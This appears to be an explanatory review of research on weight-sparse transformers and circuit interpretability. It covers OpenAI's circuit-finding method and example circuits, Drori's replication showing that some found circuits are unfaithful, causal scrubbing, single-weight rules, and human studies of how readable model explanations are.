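- a neuron
- a query, key or value channel
- a residual channel as one layer reads it
- a residual channel as one layer writes to it.

An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest feedforward circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. Other researchers have used entire attention heads as nodes, which makes the diagrams smaller but doesn't explain what happens inside each head.

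### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. Some of them are:

| Task | Choice |
|---|---|
| close a string | single or double quotation mark |
| close a list | one bracket or two |
| use a variable | the continuation for a set or for a string |
| open a file | mode for reading or writing, judging by the file's name |
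| end the first line of a loop | the form for a "for" loop or a "while" loop |

For each task, they searched for the fewest nodes with which the model can still do the task. Every node i has a learned setting τᵢ. If τᵢ is above zero, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data, which is *mean ablation*. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the settings, to minimise

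task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. Because a count gives training no slope to follow, the program uses the slope of a smooth curve when it updates the settings.

Each node has one setting for all prompts and tokens, so a circuit has to work for the whole task. By contrast, researchers who use cross-layer transcoders usually need to draw a new diagram for every prompt.

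At the end, the program adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This is the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The search depends heavily on its settings, so the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task, tuning the settings as they went. They also rescaled each finished circuit's outputs to improve its probabilities, but say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

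Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to activation patching, a common alternative that replaces an activation with its value on a paired prompt. In the task about variables, paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Swapping activations leaves the name unchanged, so patching would miss every node that handles the name, even though the model needs those nodes to do the task. In early experiments, patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

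### Sufficient and necessary

The search guarantees that a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it still does the task to the target loss when every other node is fixed at its average. To test whether the circuit is also *necessary*, the team fixed its nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model working. Performance dropped severely.

The tests of sufficiency and necessity rule out different mistakes. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms that can each close strings. A search for the smallest circuit would keep only one, which would be sufficient. But the model would still close strings with that mechanism removed, so the test of necessity would show that the circuit was missing something. Conversely, some nodes, such as those that carry the identity of the latest token, are necessary for almost everything the model does but wouldn't be sufficient for any particular task.

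Passing both tests shows that the model depends on these nodes, but not that anyone has correctly described what they do. The tests may also be too easy to pass. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts ordinary code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges. The ratio was roughly the same for accurate circuits and crude ones. Since the two models perform equally well overall, worse performance can't explain the sparse model's smaller circuits.

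However, the limit on weights could directly produce part of this difference. Suppose a circuit contains 20 residual channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every channel, giving 400 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only five channels, the same 40 nodes have 100 edges. The ratio of 16 is therefore partly a result of the limit on weights, and it doesn't show by itself that the sparse model uses fewer units for each task.

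Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, counted nodes instead, arguing that they are what a reader must interpret. Zhang pruned trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models, and used learned masks and mean ablation, as OpenAI did, to find the circuit behind the decision for each of 100 classes. To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed the circuits until they all reproduced their own models' decisions equally well.

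Removing 70 percent of the weights doubled a measure of how modular the models were, from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuits did not contain a smaller share of the nodes. The average share was 15 percent in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points higher in four pruned models. The circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70 percent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 percent, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller than their share of the weights in the dense model.

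Zhang also tested whether the circuits matter by restoring weights in a model that had been pruned but not retrained. Restoring the lost weights inside a class's own circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere repaired much less.

Zhang's result is evidence against the assumption that every sparse network has simpler circuits. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, because the networks differ in important ways. Zhang removed weights from a model that had already learned to distribute its computation across many units, and kept at least 10% of the weights. OpenAI's models kept a far smaller share and did most of their learning while the limit on nonzero weights tightened. Counting the nodes in circuits from matched sparse and dense language models would help show how much of the sixteenfold difference comes from needing fewer units.

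Even in sparse models, most circuits aren't tiny. Across the models that Gao and colleagues compared, the average circuit had hundreds or thousands of edges. The search tends to leave in some nodes that hardly affect the result, so a person can often shrink a circuit further by hand. The best examples are simple enough to draw completely on a whiteboard, as Gao and colleagues say their circuits often are, but an average circuit with a thousand edges is not.

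To test whether small circuits are understandable, the team interpreted three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so others may be harder to interpret.

### Closing a string

A Python string must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To close the string in `print("Circuit sparsity`, for example, the model has to find the opening mark several tokens back and repeat its type.

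The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

1. **Encode the mark.** The opening mark, which forms one token with the bracket before it, sets two residual channels. One channel stands for double marks and the other for single marks.
2. **Separate presence from type.** In the earliest feedforward layer, two neurons combine these channels into two new ones. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
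3. **Copy the type forward.** In layer 10, one attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
4. **Choose the closing mark.** A positive result makes the double mark more likely, and a negative result makes the single mark more likely.

The third step ignores the words in between, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and four other tokens each get 0. The softmax then gives the mark a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or about 0.99. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head writes 0.99 at the end of the line for a double mark and −0.99 for a single one.

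The circuit uses five residual channels, according to OpenAI's plain-language account. It has 12 nodes: four reads, three writes, two neurons, a query, a key and a value. Reading from a channel and writing to it count as separate nodes.

The description treats the query as a constant, so the head looks for a quotation mark whatever the latest token is. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value on all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output entirely did. The simplification is therefore good but not perfect outside the task.

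The researchers also looked at what the nodes do on ordinary code. The channel that receives the copied quote type is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero everywhere else, so it has the same meaning throughout the training data as in the task. They picked this channel as a good example, but some other nodes in the circuit have additional meanings.

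### Counting brackets

The next task is to close a list. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11` needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as `[[5, 3` needs two at the end of its last row. The circuit estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging:

1. **Detect.** Each opening bracket activates three residual channels.
2. **Average.** An attention head in layer 2 adds these channels together to form a value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's queries are almost zero, so it gives all earlier tokens the same weight. It therefore computes the average of the value over the text so far and writes it to a channel that represents nesting depth.
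3. **Apply a threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. If the depth is high enough, the head makes two closing brackets more likely.

The third step relies on an *attention sink*, an extra option with a fixed score that takes a share of the attention. If there is only one token to attend to, it receives a weight of 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12, when its score is 2 below the sink's, and 0.88 when its score is 2 above. A modest change in depth can therefore switch the head from almost off to almost on.

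#### Two attacks

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it depends on everything else in the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
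| flat list after a comment containing a bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two (wrong) |
| long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then confirmed them. For the first, they put a comment reading "Don't get distracted:" followed by an opening bracket above a flat list. Python ignores comments, but the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

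The other attack lengthened nested lists to as many as about 70 elements. The depth channel's activation shrank as the text grew, and the model eventually closed the lists with a single bracket. The errors closely followed the channel's activation. They also occurred in the complete model, with no nodes ablated, so the circuit had correctly predicted how the whole model would fail.

These predictions are stronger evidence for the description than the ablation tests are. The search chose the circuit for its performance on the original task, which included neither attack. A wrong description would have been unlikely to predict two such specific failures.

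Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This suggests that they may count brackets by averaging too, but it is weaker evidence about their mechanism, because a model could fail on long lists for other reasons, such as their rarity in its training data. Finding a depth signal in a dense model that shrinks in the same way would be more convincing.

#### What the diagram leaves out

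The diagram of this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. The model also uses attention in layer 3 to strengthen the depth signal and a later feedforward layer to turn the result into a prediction. The researchers removed these parts and scaled up two of the remaining nodes to compensate.

They warn that this kind of rescaling can be misleading because it may hide superposition. If two nodes carry mostly the same signal but one also carries something else, merging them removes the difference from the diagram. So they checked whether the layer 3 signal was just a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal. Setting the layer 3 signal to zero raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. More than four fifths of its effect was therefore redundant, and the diagram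 doesn't explain the rest.

### Keeping track of a variable's type

In the third task, a variable called `current` starts as either an empty set or an empty string. Several lines later, the model has to predict the next token, which should be `.add` if the variable is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

The last token contains only the variable's name, and the type is in the earlier token that creates the set, which lacks the name. The model connects the two in two steps. When the code creates the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name to the token with the type. Later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to locate that token and copies the type to the last token. Together, the two heads use seven attention channels.

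Gao and colleagues present this as a partial explanation. They inferred the two steps from the circuit, but the circuit doesn't separate neatly into units that each have a clear role.

### Reading a circuit without knowing the task

All three descriptions started from a known task. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to start with any unit, follow its connections and discover what it is for. That would be easier if units had few connections outside the circuit, so they counted the connections between each circuit's main parts and the rest of the model:

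| Circuit | Main parts | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| closing a string | two neurons and two attention channels | 41, including the 9 in the circuit |
| counting brackets | six channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out of the diagram |
| type of a variable | seven attention channels | 100 |

(A query and the key it pairs with count as one channel here.)

For the string circuit, someone who knew nothing about the task would have to sort through 41 connections, 32 of which serve other purposes. The researchers are optimistic that this is possible, but they think it would be difficult for the bracket-counting circuit, which has 1,500 connections in total, and perhaps for the variable-tracking one. The small diagrams therefore show how the model does one task, but not everything their units do.

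Anyone can try to trace these connections, because OpenAI has released the model with the circuits for brackets and variables as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. The model has about 0.4 billion parameters, counting zeros.

### Units that keep several meanings

Many units in the sparse models remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for the harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful however large the model is. Or the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

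Other units have one meaning but can be active to different degrees. The bracket circuit has a node with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, whereas a unit for "inside a quotation" could in principle just be on or off. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. A complete explanation of such a unit must cover what the size of its activation means as well as when it is active.

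To see how common this is, the team replaced every node in a circuit with a switch between two values and measured how much performance on the task fell. Many circuits still worked. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally lost less performance. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of the same size also helped, though it made circuits larger, so the sparsest model has the smallest circuits but not necessarily the simplest units.

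#### One weight at a time

If a unit has several meanings because each of its weights contributes to a different one, the individual weights might be easier to describe than the unit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this with their short rules for single weights, using the full range of each model's training text rather than only chosen tasks.

Researchers first set one weight in a feedforward layer to zero and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for recognising such places. In one sparse model trained on children's stories, setting a weight to zero changed predictions around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

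A good rule must include the places where the weight matters and exclude those where it doesn't. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If the weight is kept only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.002 above normal, so the rule recovers 80 percent of the weight's effect. If the weight is kept only where the rule doesn't apply, the loss is 0.009 above normal, so those places account for 10 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required the places a rule covers to recover at least 75 percent of the effect, and the other places to recover at most 25 percent. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

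The results depend heavily on how strictly they tested the rules:

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new sample of text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About half of the rules that first seemed to work in the sparse models survived the strictest test, while nearly all of those in the dense models were coincidences in the text or depended on noise in the scores. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same design and differ only in the limit on weights.

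Weights with a large effect were the easiest to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 had a reliable rule, while the dense models had hardly any weights with an effect that large. However, these rules only describe where a weight matters. Explaining what it contributes there still requires tracing the circuits it belongs to.

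## Do the small circuits show what the model computes?

A circuit explains a model only if the model works the way the circuit does. The search that Gao and colleagues used guarantees only that a few nodes can do the task when every other node is fixed at its average value. Fixing those other nodes creates a pruned network, which the circuit describes exactly, but the original model may do the task differently.

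### How a search can find the wrong circuit

One danger is that the effects of several ablations cancel out. Suppose that three nodes add to the score of the right answer. A contributes 1, B contributes 3 and C contributes −3, and the model answers correctly if the total is positive:

| Nodes left working | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 1 | right |
| A | 1 | right |
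| A and C | −2 | wrong |
| A and B | 4 | right |

The search would choose A alone, because A gives the full model's score with the fewest nodes. But removing only B makes the answer wrong, so the model also depends heavily on B, and a reader could not tell this from the circuit.

The search may also build a mechanism that the full model never used. Ablating some nodes changes the inputs to the rest, which may then behave differently, and the search keeps any combination that happens to work. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ possible combinations of 30 nodes out of 10,000. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that earlier researchers found masks that made image networks with random weights perform well. These networks had learned nothing, so their success must have come from the choice of what to remove.

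### A replication on simple sentences

The author of that 2026 post, Drori, repeated OpenAI's experiment as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Drori trained one dense model and three sparse ones on simple stories. Each had two layers, and between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero in the sparse models. The tasks used English sentences instead of code:

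| Task | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | "he" or "she" |
| two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
| question | "why do you want that key?" | question mark or full stop |

OpenAI's main result mostly held up. In the tasks with names, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. In the question task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. For example, in the task with two names, one node was positive when the first name was female and lowered the score of "him".

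Drori made one important change to OpenAI's method, setting ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. (A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite.) The evidence that follows therefore concerns a modified version of OpenAI's search. Drori later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task instead of about 10.

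#### A task that makes no sense

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Ordinary stories don't continue this way, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time.

The model does need to represent whether a name is male or female, so the search only had to find a route from that information to two unrelated words. The nonsense task also took about three times as many nodes as the real one, so a circuit's small size is still some evidence of what the model computes. But a low loss doesn't show that the full model does what the circuit does. A test of necessity would have exposed this circuit, because removing it couldn't hurt the full model's performance on a task that model can't do.

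#### A missing attention pattern

In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head gives every word the same weight. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

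Suppose the value is 3 at the name and 0 at five other words. A head that gives the name 90 percent of its attention passes on 2.7, while one that averages over all six words passes on 0.5. Both signals favor the right pronoun. But a reader of the circuit would conclude that the full model averages, and would expect it to get worse as sentences get longer. That kind of prediction came true for the bracket-counting circuit, where the full model does average. Here the prediction would be based on a mechanism that only the pruned network has.

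#### Units that change their meaning

Some nodes had one meaning in the full model and another in the pruned network. One was positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names after it. An ablation could cause this by removing a constant input. Suppose a node receives 2 from one source on every name and −2 from another on female names. Its value is 2 for male names and 0 for female names. If the ablation removes the first source, the values become 0 and −2, so the node's label changes even though the difference between male and female names is still 2.

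Other cases are harder to explain away. After pruning, one node's activation at the end of the sentence indicated whether the first name was male or female. In the full model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name. Another node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned network. Labels based on the pruned network would describe functions that the nodes don't have in the full model.

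#### One hundred searches

The last piece of evidence compares how circuits and model behave on new prompts. Drori ran the search for the two-name task only on sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right answer on all of these, but they disagree when both names have the same gender:

| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
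| leo, mia | him | him | him |
| rita, alex | her | her | her |
| leo, alex | him | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed pairs and 0.81 on pairs of the same gender, counting only "him" and "her". It must therefore use the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well enough. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on pairs of the same gender, as the rule about the second name would.

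These circuits might show part of what the model computes. The model did a little better on mixed-gender pairs, so it may also use the second name, and the search may have kept only the part of the computation that does this. Even so, the circuits would badly mislead anyone who used them to predict the model's behavior. Including same-gender pairs in the search would probably solve the problem for this task, but only because Drori knew which two rules to separate.

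### The normalisation loophole

Pruned networks can also benefit from normalisation, which divides a list of activations by its overall size before the model scores the possible next tokens. Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole list has size 20. After normalisation, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit with only two of the nodes writes a total of 1. But if pruning has also shrunk the whole list to size 2, the normalised signal is still 1/2 = 0.5, so a tenth of the nodes appear to produce the full signal.

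To close the loophole, Drori recorded the divisors in the full model and used them in the pruned network. In the example, the two nodes would then produce only 1/20 = 0.05. Circuits now had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so normalisation had accounted for much of the original circuits' small size.

Using the recorded divisors made circuits from the sparse model with 3,072 residual channels more faithful on pairs of the same gender, but circuits from the model with 1,024 channels became less faithful, which surprised Drori. The search settings may partly explain the worse result, because Drori tuned them once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs. Drori still considers recorded divisors right in principle, but they don't make circuits faithful by themselves.

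OpenAI's models also use normalisation. Replacing activations with averages probably shrinks the list less than replacing them with zeros. But Gao and colleagues also rescale each finished circuit's outputs, which can similarly make up for a weak signal.

### How far does the criticism reach?

Drori blames the search, not sparse training, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But OpenAI's main evidence for sparse training is that it makes circuits about sixteen times smaller, and OpenAI measured their size with the same kind of search. Drori therefore proposes repeating the comparison with a search that favours faithful circuits.

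Gao and colleagues had already written that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness". They defended it by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a network much more often than they help it. If so, mean ablation would tend to make circuits look worse than they are. This is plausible when someone picks an ablation without looking at the result, but much less convincing when a search tries many combinations and keeps the best, because this selects for the rare exceptions. The nonsense circuit suggests that a search can find them, at least when ablated nodes are set to zero.

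Drori's findings cast more doubt on the average circuit size than on the circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand. The account of bracket-counting predicted two errors, and the full model made both. Most of the circuits included in the average had no such check.

Telling which nodes a circuit lacks is also hard. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one alone raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 belonged to the circuit. Every circuit checked this way scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no apparent meaning. Drori suspects they only keep other activations in their usual range, in which case leaving them out of an explanation would do little harm.

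### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

Commenters on the post suggested ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or using an adversarial search to find the subset whose ablation raises the loss most.

In the example with three nodes, the search keeps only A. The adversary then removes B and leaves C working, so the score drops to −2 and the circuit fails. A circuit of A and B passes, because the score is 1 if the adversary leaves C alone and 4 if it removes C. A circuit must therefore include B to pass, as a faithful description should. An unrestricted adversary could also make good circuits fail by exploiting random noise in individual texts, so the commenters make it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch.

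*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits 28 million of them into simple parts, leaving out the weights that turn tokens into numbers. The parts it identifies as necessary must reproduce the model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which of the other parts to remove. The researchers found the adversary important for identifying the parts that affect the output, which they think casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

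In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from their full models. Two of the three circuits, including one for a task similar to Drori's task with two names, failed to behave like the full model on the worst prompts. Unfaithful circuits therefore also occur in models that are not weight-sparse.

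### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far measure which nodes matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests interpretations of those nodes. It starts from a precise hypothesis that links nodes in the model to steps in a simpler explanation, then replaces activations in every way that should preserve the model's behavior if the hypothesis is true.

The explanation of how OpenAI's model closes a string shows what this involves. It claims that one neuron represents the type of quotation mark, and that most other nodes don't matter. Causal scrubbing would test it with two kinds of replacement:

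- **Same meaning.** If the current text has a double mark, take the neuron's activation from another text with a double mark. If the neuron represents only the type of mark, the prediction should stay the same.
- **No importance.** Give each node that supposedly doesn't matter its activation from a randomly chosen text. The prediction should again stay the same.

The program works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as it can at once. It repeats this for many random choices and compares the average performance with the original model's. If the neuron also encoded the string's length, and a later layer used that information, the first kind of replacement would scramble it and performance would fall.

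The second kind of replacement, which uses values from random texts, is stricter than mean ablation. Suppose that an irrelevant node is 0 on half of all texts and 2 on the rest, and that a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 1.5) from it. The neuron's output is either 0 or 0.5. Mean ablation fixes the node at 1, a value it never has, so the neuron always outputs 0 and the pruned network is not tested with the variation that this neuron causes in the real model. Using values from random texts keeps the variation but removes its connection to the current text. Redwood Research argues that this matches the claim people want to test, which is that a node carries no relevant information, not that the model would work without it.

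Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Treating activations with the same supposed meaning as interchangeable worked for some tasks but not all. In early experiments, even a test that randomly replaced the unimportant nodes was much harder to pass than mean ablation. The researchers expect that some version of causal scrubbing will be necessary before anyone can fully trust such circuits.

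Drori thinks the test may be too strict. An explanation that gets most of a mechanism right could score badly because of what it leaves out. An explanation can also pass and still be wrong, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the test checks only which inputs a node treats alike.

### Does a task have only one circuit?

More than one circuit may pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", meaning that two different circuits both come within a small margin of the full model's performance. It measures their similarity by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten connections each that share two score 2/18, or 0.11. If both pass, performance alone can't show that either one is *the* mechanism.

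Whether a circuit passes also depends on the type of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits in dense language models by giving every removed connection its activation from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits for a code documentation task scored 0.00, while one in another model still scored 0.92. The sensitivity seems to grow with the number of connections removed, which makes it most serious for the smallest circuits.

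Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested models with a design like OpenAI's, at five levels of weight sparsity from none to 90 percent. The models learned to predict the next step of short proofs. Between the circuits of a dense model and one with 75 percent sparsity, the overlap in groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. The overlap in attention heads seemed high, but part of it came from the rule for breaking ties between equally ranked heads, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke those ties at random.

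In another, more encouraging experiment, they found that the circuits for proofs that combine several rules had nodes that the circuits for the single rules lacked. Ablating those extra nodes in a sparse model made it worse at combined proofs but preserved most of its accuracy on the single rules. So the circuits can still identify parts with a particular function, although the exact list of nodes depends on the method. These models keep at least a tenth of their weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, so the results may not carry over to those.

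Small circuits may also be incomplete in models with sparse activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model that keeps only the 8 strongest of 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer. To complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 percent of its original probability with all other neurons set to zero. When the researchers removed those 11 and kept the rest, "eat" still had a fifth of its original probability, so the circuit was probably not the only route to that word. They also set one neuron, which seemed to represent hunger, to a strongly negative value. This made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs more likely, which is better evidence for the neuron's role than the circuit's small size is.

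### Single weights, tested on all kinds of text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided several of these problems by writing rules for single weights. They removed one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model, so no other ablation could cancel the effects, and the rest of the network hardly changed. They also didn't choose a task in advance, so a weight that matters in quotations and in lists needs a rule that covers both, whereas a task circuit can show only what the weight does for its own task.

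The language model that wrote the rules saw the most affected places with eight tokens of context on either side. It wrote each rule as a short computer program, so the researchers could apply it automatically to new text. For OpenAI's model they used public Python code, because its original training data isn't available.

Their summary gives 12 to 31 percent as the share of nonzero weights with a short description in the two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one from Drori's replication. These figures lie between the results on one new sample of text and the lower results over ten samples. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the results on one new sample. The results over ten samples, about 10 and 15 percent for the sparse models, are the safest to rely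 on.

The scores in the sparse models also depended less on the choice of text. When the researchers changed the sample, about 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores between weights remained, compared with 47 percent in Pythia, a dense model. The exact shares are uncertain, since using a different language model to write the rules changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, but they were always higher in the sparse models.

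The rules for individual weights can show detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for some of these weights pick out numbers with one digit, while others pick out numbers with two or three. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seemed to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also had weights that lowered its activation for verbs of thought, such as "believed".

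Testing weights one at a time can make important weights look unimportant, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little. The rules are also mostly very simple, and usually depend on a single token. They can't easily express that a word refers to a person, for instance, so some weights that failed may have a clear role that the rules couldn't describe.

One weight in the circuit for closing strings illustrates the problem. It makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark where the string should continue. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75, and a perfect score is 1. The best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back. The rules were tested on ordinary Python code with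 the rest of the model working, so this result supports the weight's place in the circuit without relying on the search that found it.

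## Do people understand sparse models better?

An explanation can match the model and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people can use explanations, often with models far simpler than a language model, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two properties, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and another used eight. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups came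 from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The others began by guessing what their model would predict. People who saw two weights guessed much better than the rest, but people who saw eight guessed worse than people who saw none.

Being able to predict the model's prices didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a model's two weights ended up no closer to its price than people who had the eight-property model with its weights hidden. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's price.

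The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the predicted price. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. The number of weights seemed to make little difference.

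A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but had no significant effect when there was one.

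Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The researchers had used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so the same information can help someone looking for faults but hinder someone estimating a price. The experiments tested members of the public on a single linear model, and experts might do better.

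### How much people can read

Some ways of making an explanation longer slow readers down more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would still be right if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly excluding those who had failed the practice questions.

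Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each newly defined concept added about six. Going from two lines to ten therefore adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out inside the rules than when it had its own name and definition. None of these changes clearly affected people's accuracy, perhaps because they were told to put accuracy before speed.

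If the same holds for networks, the number of unfamiliar units in a circuit matters more to a reader than the number of connections. A reader has to learn what a unit called "quote type classifier" does before any of its connections make sense.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They explained a classifier of places, such as bedrooms, by scoring each class as a weighted sum of visible objects. The 125 participants, recruited online, ticked the objects they saw in a photo, and the interface calculated scores for four classes from the ticks. A comparison group saw ten example photos per class instead of concepts.

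| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example photos | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With more concepts, people took longer, recognised a smaller share of them and predicted no better. Even with eight concepts, people did barely better than with example photos, and individual scores varied so widely that the difference means little.

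Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions an explanation accounted for at different lengths, and chose the length they preferred. 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit is rough, because there was no option between 32 and 64, and most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers concede that a developer looking for bugs might accept a longer explanation.

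### Sparse and dense layers of the same network

Wong and colleagues tested sparsity most directly, by comparing sparse and dense last layers on top of the same image classifier. They showed crowd workers pictures of five randomly chosen units that a layer used for some class, along with the units' weights, but didn't name the class. The workers then chose which of three photos fitted the units best. An answer counted as correct if the model gave that photo the highest probability for the class.

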